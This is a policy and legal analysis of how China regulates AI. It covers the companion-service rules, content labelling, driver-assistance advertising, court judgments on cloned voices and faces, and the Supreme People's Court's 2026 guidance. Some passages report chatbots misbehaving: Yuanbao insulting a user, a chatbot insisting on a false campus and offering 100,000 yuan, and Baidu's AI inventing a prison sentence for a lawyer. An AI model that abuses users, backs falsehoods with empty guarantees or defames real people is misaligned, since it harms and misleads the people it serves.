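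The companies may also have welcomed an excuse to cut the service. Many users talked to only two or three characters and didn't want to pay, and adding images and sound had made the service much more expensive to run, according to 刘 and colleagues. Liu Dingding, a commentator quoted by Ma and Zhang, suspected that the platforms were cutting a business with little commercial value as well as reducing their legal risk. If so, calling the cuts "over-compliance" puts too much of the blame on the regulator.

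Alibaba's case looks more like over-compliance than ByteDance's does. Qwen withdrew its other agent functions along with the human-like ones, and it did not offer users an archive after the shutdown. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) described the withdrawal as lasting until Alibaba could work out how to comply. If Qwen brings the feature back once the standards are clear, that will suggest uncertainty was the main problem, but if it never does, the economics probably mattered more.

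The move to Maoxiang also has a weakness. According to Just Security, the app's privacy policy of 15 July reserved the right to verify ages but did not commit to doing so, and it mostly left users or guardians to turn on youth mode. That mode offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. A child who registers with a parent's phone number may never see youth mode.

### Labels on AI-made content

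In April 2026 the CAC had already summoned ByteDance over labelling in Maoxiang (called Catbox in some English reports), the video editor Jianying, and Jimeng, which hosts Seedance.

The labelling rules had been in force since 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible mark on AI-made content that could mislead people, plus a hidden mark in the file's metadata identifying the service that made it. Social media platforms must check for the hidden mark and tell viewers what they find. If the mark is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. People who post AI-made material must declare it. A service may give a user a file without the visible mark only if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

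Public worry about fakes came early. In May 2023, police in Baotou publicised the case of a man who had transferred 4.3 million yuan to a fraudster posing as his friend on a video call. But China's deepfake rules had required labels on potentially misleading content since that January, and the CAC published its more detailed labelling draft in September 2024. The best-known outcry came a few weeks later, during the October holiday, when people shared fake clips of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, swearing about various topics. That episode came too late to have started the rule, although it may have helped to keep officials interested until they issued the final text in March 2025.

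The summons is also hard to attribute to the public. Officials can find a missing label by opening an app, and the CAC regularly ran campaigns against AI abuses. Someone may have tipped off the CAC through its hotline, which would leave no public record.

After the summons, ByteDance kept Maoxiang open, and less than three months later it was sending Doubao's users there. The Companion Measures, issued in the same month as the summons, repeated the labelling duty for companion services and also required companies to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. A summons of this kind seems to be a demand to fix the product, and it doesn't stop the company from expanding it.

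The episode does show how far ordinary practice can be from a rule. More than seven months after labels became compulsory, the CAC still found fault with three products from ByteDance, one of China's richest AI companies. ByteDance couldn't blame unclear instructions, because the national standard on how to make the labels took effect on the same day as the rule. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy experts celebrated that timing as a breakthrough. Companies had no finished standard for companions, yet they made much deeper cuts to comply with the companion rules than with the labeling rule. Fear of a mistake with serious consequences may motivate companies more than clear instructions about a lower-stakes requirement.

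### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 made by Lei Jun's company, Xiaomi, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The car had been using driver assistance, software that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. According to data Xiaomi released on 1 April, the car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour when it detected an obstruction at roadworks and warned the driver, who took control about a second later. The car hit the barrier within about four seconds of the warning and caught fire. Its last recorded speed before the impact was 97 kilometres an hour.

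People online asked why the warning had come so late, whether the doors could be opened after the crash, and why Lei had taken three days to respond in public. Xiaomi's shares fell by more than 5% on 1 April. The public soon turned its anger on the whole industry's advertising. Carmakers had spent the winter competing over "smart driving", which BYD had just promised to put in even its cheapest models, and many buyers had understandably concluded that these cars could drive themselves.

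On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry called in representatives of nearly 60 carmakers and suppliers. In its published account, the ministry told companies to test driver assistance thoroughly, state clearly what it can't do, and stop exaggerating. People who attended described tougher instructions, which banned terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" from advertisements and barred companies from testing unfinished driver-assistance software on customers' cars through remote updates without approval.

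The April meeting took place less than three weeks after the crash, but it was officially about carrying out a notice that the ministry and the market regulator had issued at the end of February, a month before the crash. That notice forbade exaggerated claims about driver assistance and required carmakers to file software updates with the authorities before sending them out. The crash and the public anger that followed probably made the ministry enforce this policy sooner and more strictly, but they didn't create it. The reported ban on particular words and on testing with customers also went into more detail than the February notice.

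Carmakers changed their marketing before their software. At the Shanghai motor show a week later, they talked much less about smart driving and much more about safety, and Xiaomi soon renamed its own system "assisted driving". In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s through a remote update because the highway driver-assistance system could fail to recognise or respond properly to unusual situations. That month the industry ministry published a draft compulsory safety standard for driver assistance, with track tests, road tests and checks that the driver is paying attention, and proposed applying it from 2027.

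Public concern probably had more influence on the rules for door handles. In May 2025 the ministry formally began drafting a compulsory standard for them, after this crash and earlier ones had raised public fears that electric handles would trap people inside. It finished the standard in early 2026. From January 2027 new models will need handles that work mechanically, so carmakers had to give up a feature they liked.

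An earlier death gives some reason to doubt that the advertising limits will last. In August 2021 Lin Wenqin, a well-known entrepreneur, died in a crash while using the driver assistance in a Nio electric car. People complained then too that carmakers were advertising driver assistance as self-driving. The industry ministry had just finished instructions for companies to explain their systems' limits to drivers, and these became public on the day of the crash. By early 2025 the same kind of advertising was widespread. The 2025 instructions have a better chance of lasting because they are more specific and a compulsory standard may back them.

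The ministry also remained open to the technology. In December 2025 it approved China's first two car models that can take over the driving entirely in certain conditions, such as slow traffic on particular roads. As with robotaxis in Wuhan, officials restrained the industry in ways that made it easier to keep promoting it.

### How a rule compares with an apology

| Response | How long it took | Who had to change |
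|---|---|---|
| Tencent's apology for Yuanbao's insult | A few days | Nobody, visibly |
| ByteDance's limits on Seedance 2.0 | One day after the complaint | One company |
| Industry ministry's meeting on driver assistance | 18 days after the crash | Nearly 60 companies |
| Companion Measures | 200 days from draft to force | Every companion service open to the public in mainland China |
| Labelling rules | Nearly a year from draft to force | AI services, social platforms and their users |

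The slow responses cover more companies, so victims don't have to win the same argument against each one. The Florida teenager's mother sued two companies, Character.AI and Google, after her son died. Under the Companion Measures, a Chinese parent can report any app that offers a child a virtual girlfriend, without first showing that the child was harmed.

The final rules probably don't cover Yuanbao's abusive reply of January 2026, though the December draft's ban on insults would likely have done so. The final text also bans verbal abuse, but its narrower April definition exempts work assistants that don't form a continuing emotional bond, and the user had wanted help with website code. The regulator seems to have excluded rudeness by ordinary chatbots when it agreed to leave general chatbots out of these rules.

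A broad rule also affects smaller companies only if someone checks on them. Just Security reported that many smaller companion apps kept running after the big platforms shut down their characters. The makers of these apps have less to lose. 刘 and colleagues found that some developers release near-identical apps under several names, mostly for customers abroad. Users who followed their characters from Doubao to a smaller app may have ended up with fewer protections than they had before the rules took effect.

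## Court judgments on cloned voices and copied faces

People whose voice or face turns up in an AI product can sue the company without waiting for officials to enforce a rule. A voice actor, a video blogger and a parenting expert are among those who have won. How much this worries other companies depends on how hard such cases are to prove and what the loser has to give up.

### What the Civil Code protects

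The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) has a separate book on personality rights. It defines a likeness as an external image, in a video, drawing or other medium, that lets people identify a particular person. Nobody may make, use or publish that image without the person's consent, with exceptions such as news reporting and private study. The Code also forbids faking someone's image with information technology. A single sentence extends the rules on likeness to voices, with the necessary adjustments.

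Judges have had to work out those adjustments. Most people recognise a face they know at a glance, but an audiobook listener may know a narrator's voice well without knowing whose it is.

A claimant therefore has to show recognisability, meaning that the public can tell whose voice or face was copied. She also has to show that the company lacked her consent or went beyond it. To get damages, she normally has to prove that the company was at fault. A company that had good reason to think it held a licence may only have to stop using the copy and apologise.

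Harm is the hardest part of these cases to measure. A voice actor can point to lost work but can rarely prove how much of the loss the copy caused, so judges estimate. The Code requires them to consider both sides' occupations, how far the infringement spread, the degree of fault, and the company's purpose and methods.

Some of the Code's general rules favour claimants. People can license the use of their personality rights but cannot transfer or waive them. Judges must read an unclear licence of a likeness in favour of the person shown. A claimant can request an apology or an order to stop the infringement without any time limit. Someone with evidence that a company is about to infringe can also ask a court to prevent it if waiting would cause irreparable harm.

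### Yin v Company A and others

Yin, a voice actor, found her voice in online audiobooks, according to China Daily's *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights*. She had never agreed to let anyone clone it. She traced the voice to an app and sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court in 2023.

The court described how Yin's voice reached the app in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases. Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company passed the audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product that reads any typed text aloud in Yin's voice. The software company sold the product on another firm's cloud platform. A distributor bought it on behalf of the app operator, which connected it to its app without altering it.

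All five companies denied wrongdoing. The app operator relied on its purchase from the software company, the software company relied on the media company, and the media company relied on its copyright, according to CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld*.

The judges decided that a company that owns the copyright in a recording can sell that recording, but the right to make a machine speak new sentences in the performer's voice still belongs to the performer. The media company had therefore licensed a right it didn't own. Similarly, under the Civil Code, someone who owns the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it.

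Recognisability was fairly easy to establish because the software company had used only Yin's voice. The judges listened to the AI voice in court and found that it closely matched her timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. They held that an AI voice is recognisable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person. They had in mind a listener who had heard that person repeatedly or over a long time.

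| Defendant | Its part | Apology | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Supplied the recordings | No | Yes |
| Software company | Built and sold the AI voice | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud platform | Hosted the sale | No | No |
| Distributor | Bought the voice for the app operator | No | No |
| App operator | Offered the voice to its users | Yes | No |

The app operator did not have to pay damages because it had paid a reasonable price and reasonably believed that the voice was licensed, according to an informal case summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan, and the court awarded her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) after considering the price of similar products and how often people had played the voice. The court didn't need to order anyone to stop, because the software company and the app operator had already withdrawn their products.

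The judges heard the case on 12 December 2023, according to Akin Gump's *China's First AI Voice Infringement Case* (2023). They ruled on 23 April 2024, and nobody appealed. In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court named the case one of its non-binding typical cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025).

### The "Meng Shuai" judgment

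In December 2024, a court in Chengdu rejected a similar claim. Shi, a professional voice actor who worked in advertising, audiobooks and corporate videos, sued the company behind a dubbing app. He said the app's AI voice "Meng Shuai" was a clone of his own. He asked for 79,500 yuan: 70,000 for lost income, 5,000 for distress and 4,500 for his lawyer.

Shi ran both voices through an online voiceprint service, which scored them 88% to 95% similar. The company then used the same service to compare a man's voice with a woman's and got a score above 60%. The company also presented a recording contract and licences for its voice material, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook published by a Beijing Party office that oversees legal affairs.

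The court decided that the service was too unreliable to prove copying by itself. That seems reasonable, although a score of 95% could still be some evidence of copying when unrelated voices score 60%. Shi would have needed to show how rarely two different people score that high.

The judges also listened for themselves and found that Shi changed his delivery to suit each script, so his voice had only a weak link to his identity, and that an ordinary listener wouldn't connect "Meng Shuai" with him. They held that people have to tolerate AI voices that sound reasonably similar to theirs unless infringement is proven. The court awarded Shi nothing, and he didn't appeal.

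### Different facts or a different standard?

The two cases differed in their facts, and the courts applied different tests of recognisability. The source of Yin's clone was known, while the company in Chengdu had documents suggesting that its voice came from other people. The Beijing judges accepted recognition by people in the relevant field, but the Chengdu judges required recognition by the general public.

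Yin would have struggled under the Chengdu court's standard, since few members of the public can name an audiobook narrator. Shi would have done better under the Beijing court's, because he could have called regular advertising clients as witnesses. The licences would still have been an obstacle, though. If the company really had built "Meng Shuai" from other people's recordings, the resemblance was a coincidence, and the Beijing ruling doesn't make a coincidental resemblance unlawful.

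Shi would therefore probably have lost on the facts alone, and the stricter standard made his loss almost certain. The standard matters more for future voice actors, because under the Chengdu approach an actor who isn't famous would lose even if she could prove that a company trained on her recordings.

Part of the factual difference came from the Chengdu court's own choices. As the intellectual-property firm Marks & Clerk pointed out, the court didn't make the company disclose its training data, which left Shi to prove something that only the company could know. Beijing judges had handled a similar problem differently in a dispute between two companies. One had launched an effect that turned live video of a person into a cartoon, and seven weeks later a rival launched a nearly identical one, which it said a contractor had developed independently. After experts found the two AI models almost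 the same in structure and settings, the court expected the rival to prove this claim. The rival couldn't, and had to pay 1.6 million yuan.

If judges treated voices the same way, a company would have to explain where its voice came from once a claimant showed a strong resemblance to her own voice and showed that the company could have obtained her recordings. Shi's voiceprint scores may have been too weak to establish that resemblance.

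The general-public standard may not last. Even the lawyer who defended the app company wrote in the casebook that when the claimant is a voice actor, courts could consider whether people in the industry would recognise the voice. For faces, the Beijing Internet Court has accepted recognition by a much smaller group than the general public. In one case, a man used AI to turn a fellow photography enthusiast's profile picture into a revealing cartoon and posted it in their WeChat group. The judges found it sufficient that the other members could tell who it was. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions also protect people whose voices companies use for training without consent, if the result is recognisable.

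### Sales videos, AI companions and face-swapping

Celebrities can more easily show that a cloned voice is recognisable as theirs. Li, a well-known expert on education and parenting, found a shop using videos of his talks and an AI copy of his voice to sell parenting books. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in his favour (MLex, *Chinese court expands voice rights to cover AI clones in e-commerce dispute*, August 2025). His fame in that field helped because people watching a video about parenting books were likely to think of him.

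An online promoter had posted the videos in return for a share of the business. The shop hadn't made them, but the court held it jointly liable because it could review what its promoters posted and hadn't checked whether Li had agreed. This ruling is stricter than the one on the app operator in Yin's case. One difference is that the app operator had bought what looked like a licensed product, while the shop had no reason to think that a famous expert was endorsing its books for nothing.

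An earlier judgment dealt with the design of a bookkeeping app that let users create AI companions. Many users based theirs on a celebrity called He, giving the character his name and photos and choosing a relationship, such as boyfriend or brother. The app recommended the character to other users. It also had users upload and vet pictures and lines of dialogue, which it inserted into chats as flirtatious messages.

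The company argued, in effect, that its users had done the copying. A company that only hosts what users upload normally has to act only after someone complains, but the judges found that this one had organised the copying through its rules and algorithms. They held it liable for using He's name and likeness and for violating his dignity, since users could feel that they were really talking to him. The company appealed, then dropped the appeal. The court's reasoning applies to any companion app that steers users towards characters based on real people.

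The face-swapping case shows a limit of judging likeness by recognisability. Liao made short videos in historical costume. A company replaced Liao's face in the videos and sold them as templates into which users could put their own faces. The make-up, clothes, lighting and camera moves were still Liao's, but viewers saw someone else, so the Beijing Internet Court found no violation of Liao's likeness rights.

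Liao won on personal information instead. The software had to collect and analyse Liao's face before replacing it, and the company had no consent for that. The company had to apologise and compensate Liao for distress, even though it had used another firm's face-swapping technology. The ruling gives people a claim when a company processes their face without consent, even if the face doesn't appear in the result. The limits of this claim are unclear, because the Code also allows reasonable processing of information that people have already made public, unless they object or the processing harms an important interest of theirs. Bloggers publish their faces as part of their work, so later defendants may well rely on that exception.

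### miHoYo's 63 voices

Companies can also sue over a copied voice, under different laws. miHoYo, the Shanghai company behind the game *Genshin Impact*, found that a voice-changing app was selling AI versions of 63 of its characters' voices, which buyers could use when speaking to friends online. The app advertised the voices with pictures of the characters and demonstrated them with samples of the original dialogue.

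The app company admitted training on about a minute of a character's audio mixed with other material. It argued that the output varied with each user and that any rights in the voices belonged to the actors, according to Zotomayor (2026), in *AI voice service ordered to pay miHoYo $112K*. On 30 June 2026 a court in Shanghai's Pudong district ruled against the company. The judges decided that players recognised the game by its characters' voices, much as shoppers recognise a product by its packaging, and that the app's copies misled people into thinking miHoYo had approved them. They found that this was unfair competition and that using the artwork infringed copyright.

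The actors' contracts gave miHoYo the commercial rights in their performances. Judge Xu Hongtao also told China National Radio's *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚 AI变声服务如何越了界？* (2026) that a character's sex, skills and role in the game shape its voice more than the actor's personality does. Xu added that companies can still imitate general ways of speaking and basic vocal qualities.

A lawyer interviewed in *米哈游诉AI变声软件判赔75万元，律师：角色声音可作商业标识* (吴, 2026) thought the actors could still bring their own claims under the Civil Code. They might struggle to win, because players who hear the copy will probably think of the character rather than the actor. Shi lost partly because he varied his voice, which actors must also do to play characters. The company can therefore win where a performer would lose, but the actors get a share of the money only if their contracts entitle them to it.

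| Claimant | What the defendant copied | Asked for (yuan) | Won (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin, voice actor | One voice | 600,000 | 250,000 |
| Shi, voice actor | One voice (not proved) | 79,500 | 0 |
| miHoYo | 63 characters' voices, plus artwork | 5 million | 750,000 |
| Maker of the cartoon effect | An AI model's structure and settings | Over 5 million | 1.6 million |

miHoYo won three times as much as Yin, but only about 12,000 yuan per character. The court wouldn't count all of the defendant's revenue as profit from copying, because the app offered more than 500 voice packs and miHoYo's characters accounted for only some of them. It counted only sales of the copied packs, according to The Paper's *上海首例涉AI声音仿冒不正当竞争案* (2026).

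### What an award costs a company

A company deciding whether to clone voices without permission can estimate its expected damages as *n* × *q* × *A*, where *n* is the number of voices, *q* is the chance that each speaker sues and wins, and *A* is the typical award.

Suppose the award *A* is 250,000 yuan, as in Yin's case, and the chance *q* that the company has to pay it is 10%. The company then pays an average of 25,000 yuan for each voice it copies. If a speaker would charge more than that for permission, copying the voice without permission costs less. The 10% is only a guess, and the true figure may be lower because many people never find out that a company has copied them.

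Damages of 250,000 yuan are tiny for a large business. Mobvoi, a Beijing company that sells AI voice-over software and smartwatches, had revenue of about 500 million yuan in 2022, according to TechNode's *AI and electronics maker Mobvoi files for Hong Kong IPO* (2023). Nothing connects Mobvoi to these cases, but a company with its revenue takes in 250,000 yuan in less than five hours. If it cloned 100 voices at the same 10% risk, it would expect to pay 2.5 million yuan, or 0.5% of a year's revenue. Voice cloning would bring in only part of that revenue, so the damages would weigh more heavily on a small firm that sold nothing else.

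miHoYo's case shows a further weakness. The voice packs sold for 19 to 59 yuan each, and users had activated the most popular one more than 1.92 million times, according to 快科技's *米哈游《原神》角色声音被盗获赔75万！上海首例AI声音仿冒案宣判* (2026). Activations aren't sales, since one buyer can use a pack every day. At those prices, the company would have taken in 750,000 yuan by selling between about 12,700 and 39,500 packs across all 63 characters.

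Since the court based the award on sales of the copied packs, the company may have lost roughly what it gained. An award that size would deter copying only if every copier were sure to lose in court. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of losing, the award has to be ten times its gain before copying stops being profitable on average. Legal fees and bad publicity make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

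An order to stop can cost a company far more than damages, depending on what the company has to remove. For example, if a voice feature with 500 equally popular voices earns a profit of 2 million yuan a year, removing one voice costs at most 4,000 yuan a year, and less if users switch to another. Closing the whole feature for a year costs 2 million yuan, as much as eight damages awards of 250,000 yuan. A stop order therefore matters much more to a company whose product depends on the disputed method, such as an app that sells only celebrity companions, than to one that can delete a single item from a menu.

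Damages become a real constraint when one ruling makes many others likely. If the 100 people in the Mobvoi-sized example learned that courts side with claimants like them, and *q* rose from 10% to 60%, the expected bill would rise from 2.5 million to 15 million yuan. The Supreme People's Court's endorsement of Yin's case makes such a rise more likely. So far, most claimants have sued individually, and each has had to pay for a lawyer and gather her own evidence.

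A person whose voice a company has copied often benefits more from an order to stop than from money, especially if the order comes early. miHoYo discovered the copies in 2025 but didn't win its first judgment until mid-2026, after many buyers already had their packs. The Code's provision for stopping an infringement in advance could shorten that wait, but an ordinary voice actor may struggle to prove at the outset that the voice is hers. Shi had trouble proving this at trial.

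### Who gets sued, and what they changed

Most of the defendants in these cases, including a dubbing app, a bookshop, a face-swapping app and a voice changer, sold or used a specific copy of someone's voice or face. None of the voice and face judgments above went against a company for offering a general-purpose chatbot or video model. This is partly because a named voice on a menu is easier to use as evidence: it stays the same from day to day, so a claimant can record it and bring it to court. A general model may produce a familiar voice only when a user asks for it, and the company can blame the user.

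Chinese courts often publish their cases without the companies' names. Outsiders can't always tell how big a defendant is, so they shouldn't conclude that courts go after only small resellers. In Yin's case, the software company that built the AI voice had to pay, while the reseller, an app that offered the voice to the public, only had to apologise. This puts the financial risk on the company best able to check the speaker's consent. But it also gives an app operator little reason to check for itself, as long as the price looks normal and the seller claims to have a licence.

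The withdrawal of Yin's voice is the clearest product change in any of these cases. Two companies removed it before the judgment, so the lawsuit, or the complaint behind it, probably prompted the removal. In a dispute over data for training speech software, a company that had put 200 hours of another firm's Mandarin recordings on its website also deleted them after receiving the court papers. It still had to pay 102,300 yuan later. In both disputes, the defendants could easily remove the disputed item and keep the rest of their business.

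Changes at companies that nobody has sued are harder to see, and may come mainly through lawyers' advice. After Yin's case, Marks & Clerk advised businesses to get separate consent from a speaker for the recording and for any use with AI. The lawyer who won the Chengdu case told voice companies to license their material and keep the paperwork, which had helped the lawyer's client win.

Companies could also learn from the Chengdu case that if they blend several voices, a court may find none of them recognisable. That lesson is less welcome because the blend would still use people's voices without their permission, and no single speaker could easily prove it. miHoYo's opponent had also mixed its recordings and lost, but it had labelled the result with a famous character's picture, which a more careful company would leave off.

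## Other lawsuits and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidance on AI

People in China also sue over AI for reasons other than copied voices and faces. One man sued a chatbot company over a wrong answer, a lawyer sued Baidu over a prison sentence that its AI search had made up, and workers have challenged employers who replaced them with software. Judges had no national guidance on such disputes until 7 September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI cases (the 2026 Opinions).

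### A wrong answer and an empty promise

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. Liang then pasted in admissions information from the university's website. The chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang. He sued in that court for 9,999 yuan.

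The plaintiff lost what the Chinese press calls the country's first case over an AI "hallucination", a plausible falsehood that an AI system makes up. The judges held that the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan wasn't binding on anyone. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. If the judges had decided otherwise, users could have made money by prompting chatbots to make generous offers.

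The court also found that the company wasn't at fault for the wrong answer. According to Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), the court held that a provider must screen strictly for content that the law prohibits, but that no rule requires it to guarantee that everything else is accurate, and that current technology couldn't check so many answers. The company had also warned its users about errors.

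Liang had spotted the mistake himself, so it was hard for him to prove a loss. A student who missed a university place because of a chatbot's answer would have a more sympathetic case, but would still have to show that the company did something wrong.

### An invented prison sentence

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had a stronger claim. In September 2024 he looked himself up on Baidu and found an AI-written answer with a false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. The answer included a photo of him in his lawyer's robe.

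Li sent Baidu a legal letter and complained repeatedly through its phone line and Beijing's government hotline, but the falsehood never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). He sued for its removal, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan in lost earnings and damages for distress. Baidu argued that nobody can foresee a hallucination, and that making it pay for the limits of a new technology would be too harsh.

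On appeal, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held Baidu liable for harming Li's reputation. The judges reasoned that Baidu had produced and published the answer, because it had gathered the information, processed it and displayed it to the public. Baidu therefore had to take more care than a site that only hosts other people's posts, they held. But they ordered only a written apology, because the technology was young and Baidu had taken steps to repair the damage.

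The facts of the two cases help explain their different results. Liang received a wrong fact about a university, while Baidu accused Li, who was identifiable, of a crime in an answer his clients could read. Baidu also knew about the problem because Li kept complaining. The judgment is still a weak deterrent, because by June 2026, 21 months after he found the answer, Li had won an apology but no money.

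Courts have been less forgiving of people who publish false claims written by a chatbot. In a case described in the Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), a man asked an AI to write a video script about a livestreamer who had died. He hadn't checked the script's claim that the streamer's team had pushed for more broadcasts although a doctor had advised rest, and he had to apologise to the streamer's agency and compensate it. A court in Hangzhou made a blogger pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that presented an unrelated business as a subsidiary of a well-known company.

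### Workers replaced by AI

Chinese labour law lets an employer dismiss someone when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Employers have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators rejected this argument. A company had switched to automated collection of map data and dismissed a worker who had collected it by hand. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an event outside its control. In spring 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a similar ruling. After AI took over the work of a quality-control supervisor named Zhou, a technology company offered him a different job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed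 him when he refused.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace people but don't forbid it. A lawful dismissal on this ground usually costs one month's pay for each year of service, plus a month's notice. An unlawful one costs twice the severance, or the worker can ask for the job back. A company that unlawfully dismisses someone after ten years therefore owes about 20 months' pay instead of 10 or 11. It can avoid the doubled severance by retraining the worker, offering a comparable job or letting a fixed-term contract run out.

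The rulings impose costs on companies that use AI, and AI vendors lose business only if those customers buy less. The rulings also let the state show concern about job losses at employers' expense.

### How the Supreme People's Court wrote the 2026 Opinions

Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* calls the 2026 Opinions a judicial policy document. They are not a statute or a formal judicial interpretation and create no new law, but they guide judges in applying the Civil Code and other existing laws. A judge can use the Opinions to explain a decision but must base the decision on the underlying law. Lower courts will probably still follow them closely, because the higher courts that hear appeals have the same guidance.

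The Supreme People's Court set up a drafting group in 2025 and consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments. In April 2026 it announced that guidance was coming (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). The court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, then reviewed the draft word by word.

*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜, 2026), an unusually frank account of the discussion in the court's own newspaper, reports that committee members wanted judges to curb AI developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. One view in the committee was that companies that take the profits should also bear the liability. The drafters gave more weight to how new the industry is and how little experience courts have with it, and chose rules that are more lenient toward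 providers. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back the technology.

The lenient side had support from the court's president, Zhang Jun, who had told the national legislature in March that judges were leaving the industry a "margin for error", according to *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026).

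Public concern influenced which problems the document covers. The Supreme People's Court said many people were worried about the document's subjects, such as face-swapping and hallucinations. The committee also had the drafters add a passage on digital copies of the dead, which had become a popular topic. But the newspaper's list of those consulted includes companies and leaves out users and victims, and the document's provisions on who pays for harm favor companies.

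### Fault and the notice rule

Under Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), someone harmed by an AI system normally has to show that the company was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what risks it carried, and what the company did, or could technically have done, to prevent harm.

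The exceptions can decide a case. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that mishandles someone's data must prove it was not at fault. Makers of defective products are liable even without fault. A victim's lawyer will therefore try to frame a case as one about personal data or a defective product. The video blogger in the face-swapping case, for example, lost the likeness claim but won the personal information claim.

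Article 7 applies the fault principle to generative AI through a notice rule. If a model produces something that violates a person's reputation, privacy or similar rights, that person can notify the provider. The notice must include initial evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. A provider that doesn't promptly stop the model from generating the content is liable for the harm. If a user deliberately prompted the model to produce it, the user is liable too. In that case, a provider that receives a notice must also take steps such as blocking the prompts. The text doesn't define "promptly" in hours or days.

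The drafters borrowed this from the Civil Code's rule for websites, which usually become liable for a user's post only if they ignore a complaint about it. They thought generative AI resembled older online services closely enough to justify the same treatment. One objection is that a forum stores what other people write, while a chatbot company's own model writes the text. The Nanjing judges took this view of Baidu. Li would probably win under either approach because he complained so often, but a person who never complained would have a better chance under the Nanjing court's reasoning than under Article 7.

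The notice rule also changes a company's incentives. Suppose a chatbot makes damaging false statements about 1,000 people, 50 of them find out and complain, and the company deals with 48 of those complaints in time. Only two people then have a straightforward claim for damages under Article 7. The company has a strong reason to handle complaints well but much less reason to prevent the 950 errors that drew no complaint.

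Complying can still be hard because, unlike a post deleted from a website, a model's falsehood may reappear in different words. The quickest fix is to block all answers about the person, but this also blocks true answers and affects other people with the same name.

### When a company should have known

The Civil Code's notice rule for websites has an exception, known as the red-flag rule. A website shares liability with a user if it does nothing when it knows, or should know, that the user is infringing someone's rights, even if nobody has complained.

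The 2026 Opinions contain no such article. The adjudication committee nevertheless believed that courts may apply the rule to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement, and the drafters confirmed this in a published commentary, according to 姜. The omission made the Opinions look more lenient than the committee's view. It also lets a company's lawyer contest the rule's use, because a claimant has to rely on the Civil Code and a commentary.

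The rule fits some AI cases better than others. The developer of an app advertised as able to undress people in photos can hardly claim that it needed a complaint to learn what users were doing. The same is true of the developer of the bookkeeping app whose design encouraged users to copy a celebrity. The rule fits hallucinations less well, because the Civil Code refers to a user who infringes, and no user had asked for the false conviction that Baidu's AI made up. Judges would have to interpret the rule broadly to cover hallucinations.

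### Faces, voices, the dead and training data

Article 4 confirms most of what the Beijing Internet Court decided in its voice and face cases. Making a recognisable digital copy of someone and using or publishing it without consent violates that person's rights, and so does training on a voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Anyone who makes the copy say false or damaging things can also be liable for harming the person's reputation.

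The Chengdu and Beijing courts had differed on whether the general public has to recognise the voice or only people in the trade, and the article doesn't settle this.

Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital copy of a dead person if it harms the person's name, likeness or reputation. Relatives may disagree, for example when one child wants to talk to a copy of a parent and another finds it degrading. A company selling such copies would therefore be wise to get consent from more than one relative.

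Article 6 is more favorable to developers. Training a model on personal information that people have lawfully made public generally doesn't infringe their rights, as long as the use is reasonable and they haven't expressly refused. If the training would have a major effect on someone, the company must get their consent where the law requires it. To decide whether a use is reasonable, judges should consider how sensitive the information is, whether the model needs it, and what uses the person could have expected when publishing it.

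Together, the two articles suggest how a court might treat a dispute like the one over Pan Tianhong's voice in ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. ByteDance could argue that training on his public videos was reasonable, but it would have a much harder time defending a feature that gave other people a recognisable copy of his voice. This pushes companies towards filtering a model's outputs rather than limiting its training data.

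The Opinions also give buyers a claim against a seller who uses a fake celebrity to deceive them. Under consumer law, a defrauded buyer can claim extra compensation of three times the price, or 500 yuan if that is more. If 1,000 people bought a 50-yuan book because of a faked endorsement and all sued successfully, the seller would owe 500,000 yuan on top of refunds, twice what the voice actor Yin won. The actual total would be far smaller because few people will sue over a 50-yuan book.

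### Two copyright questions left open

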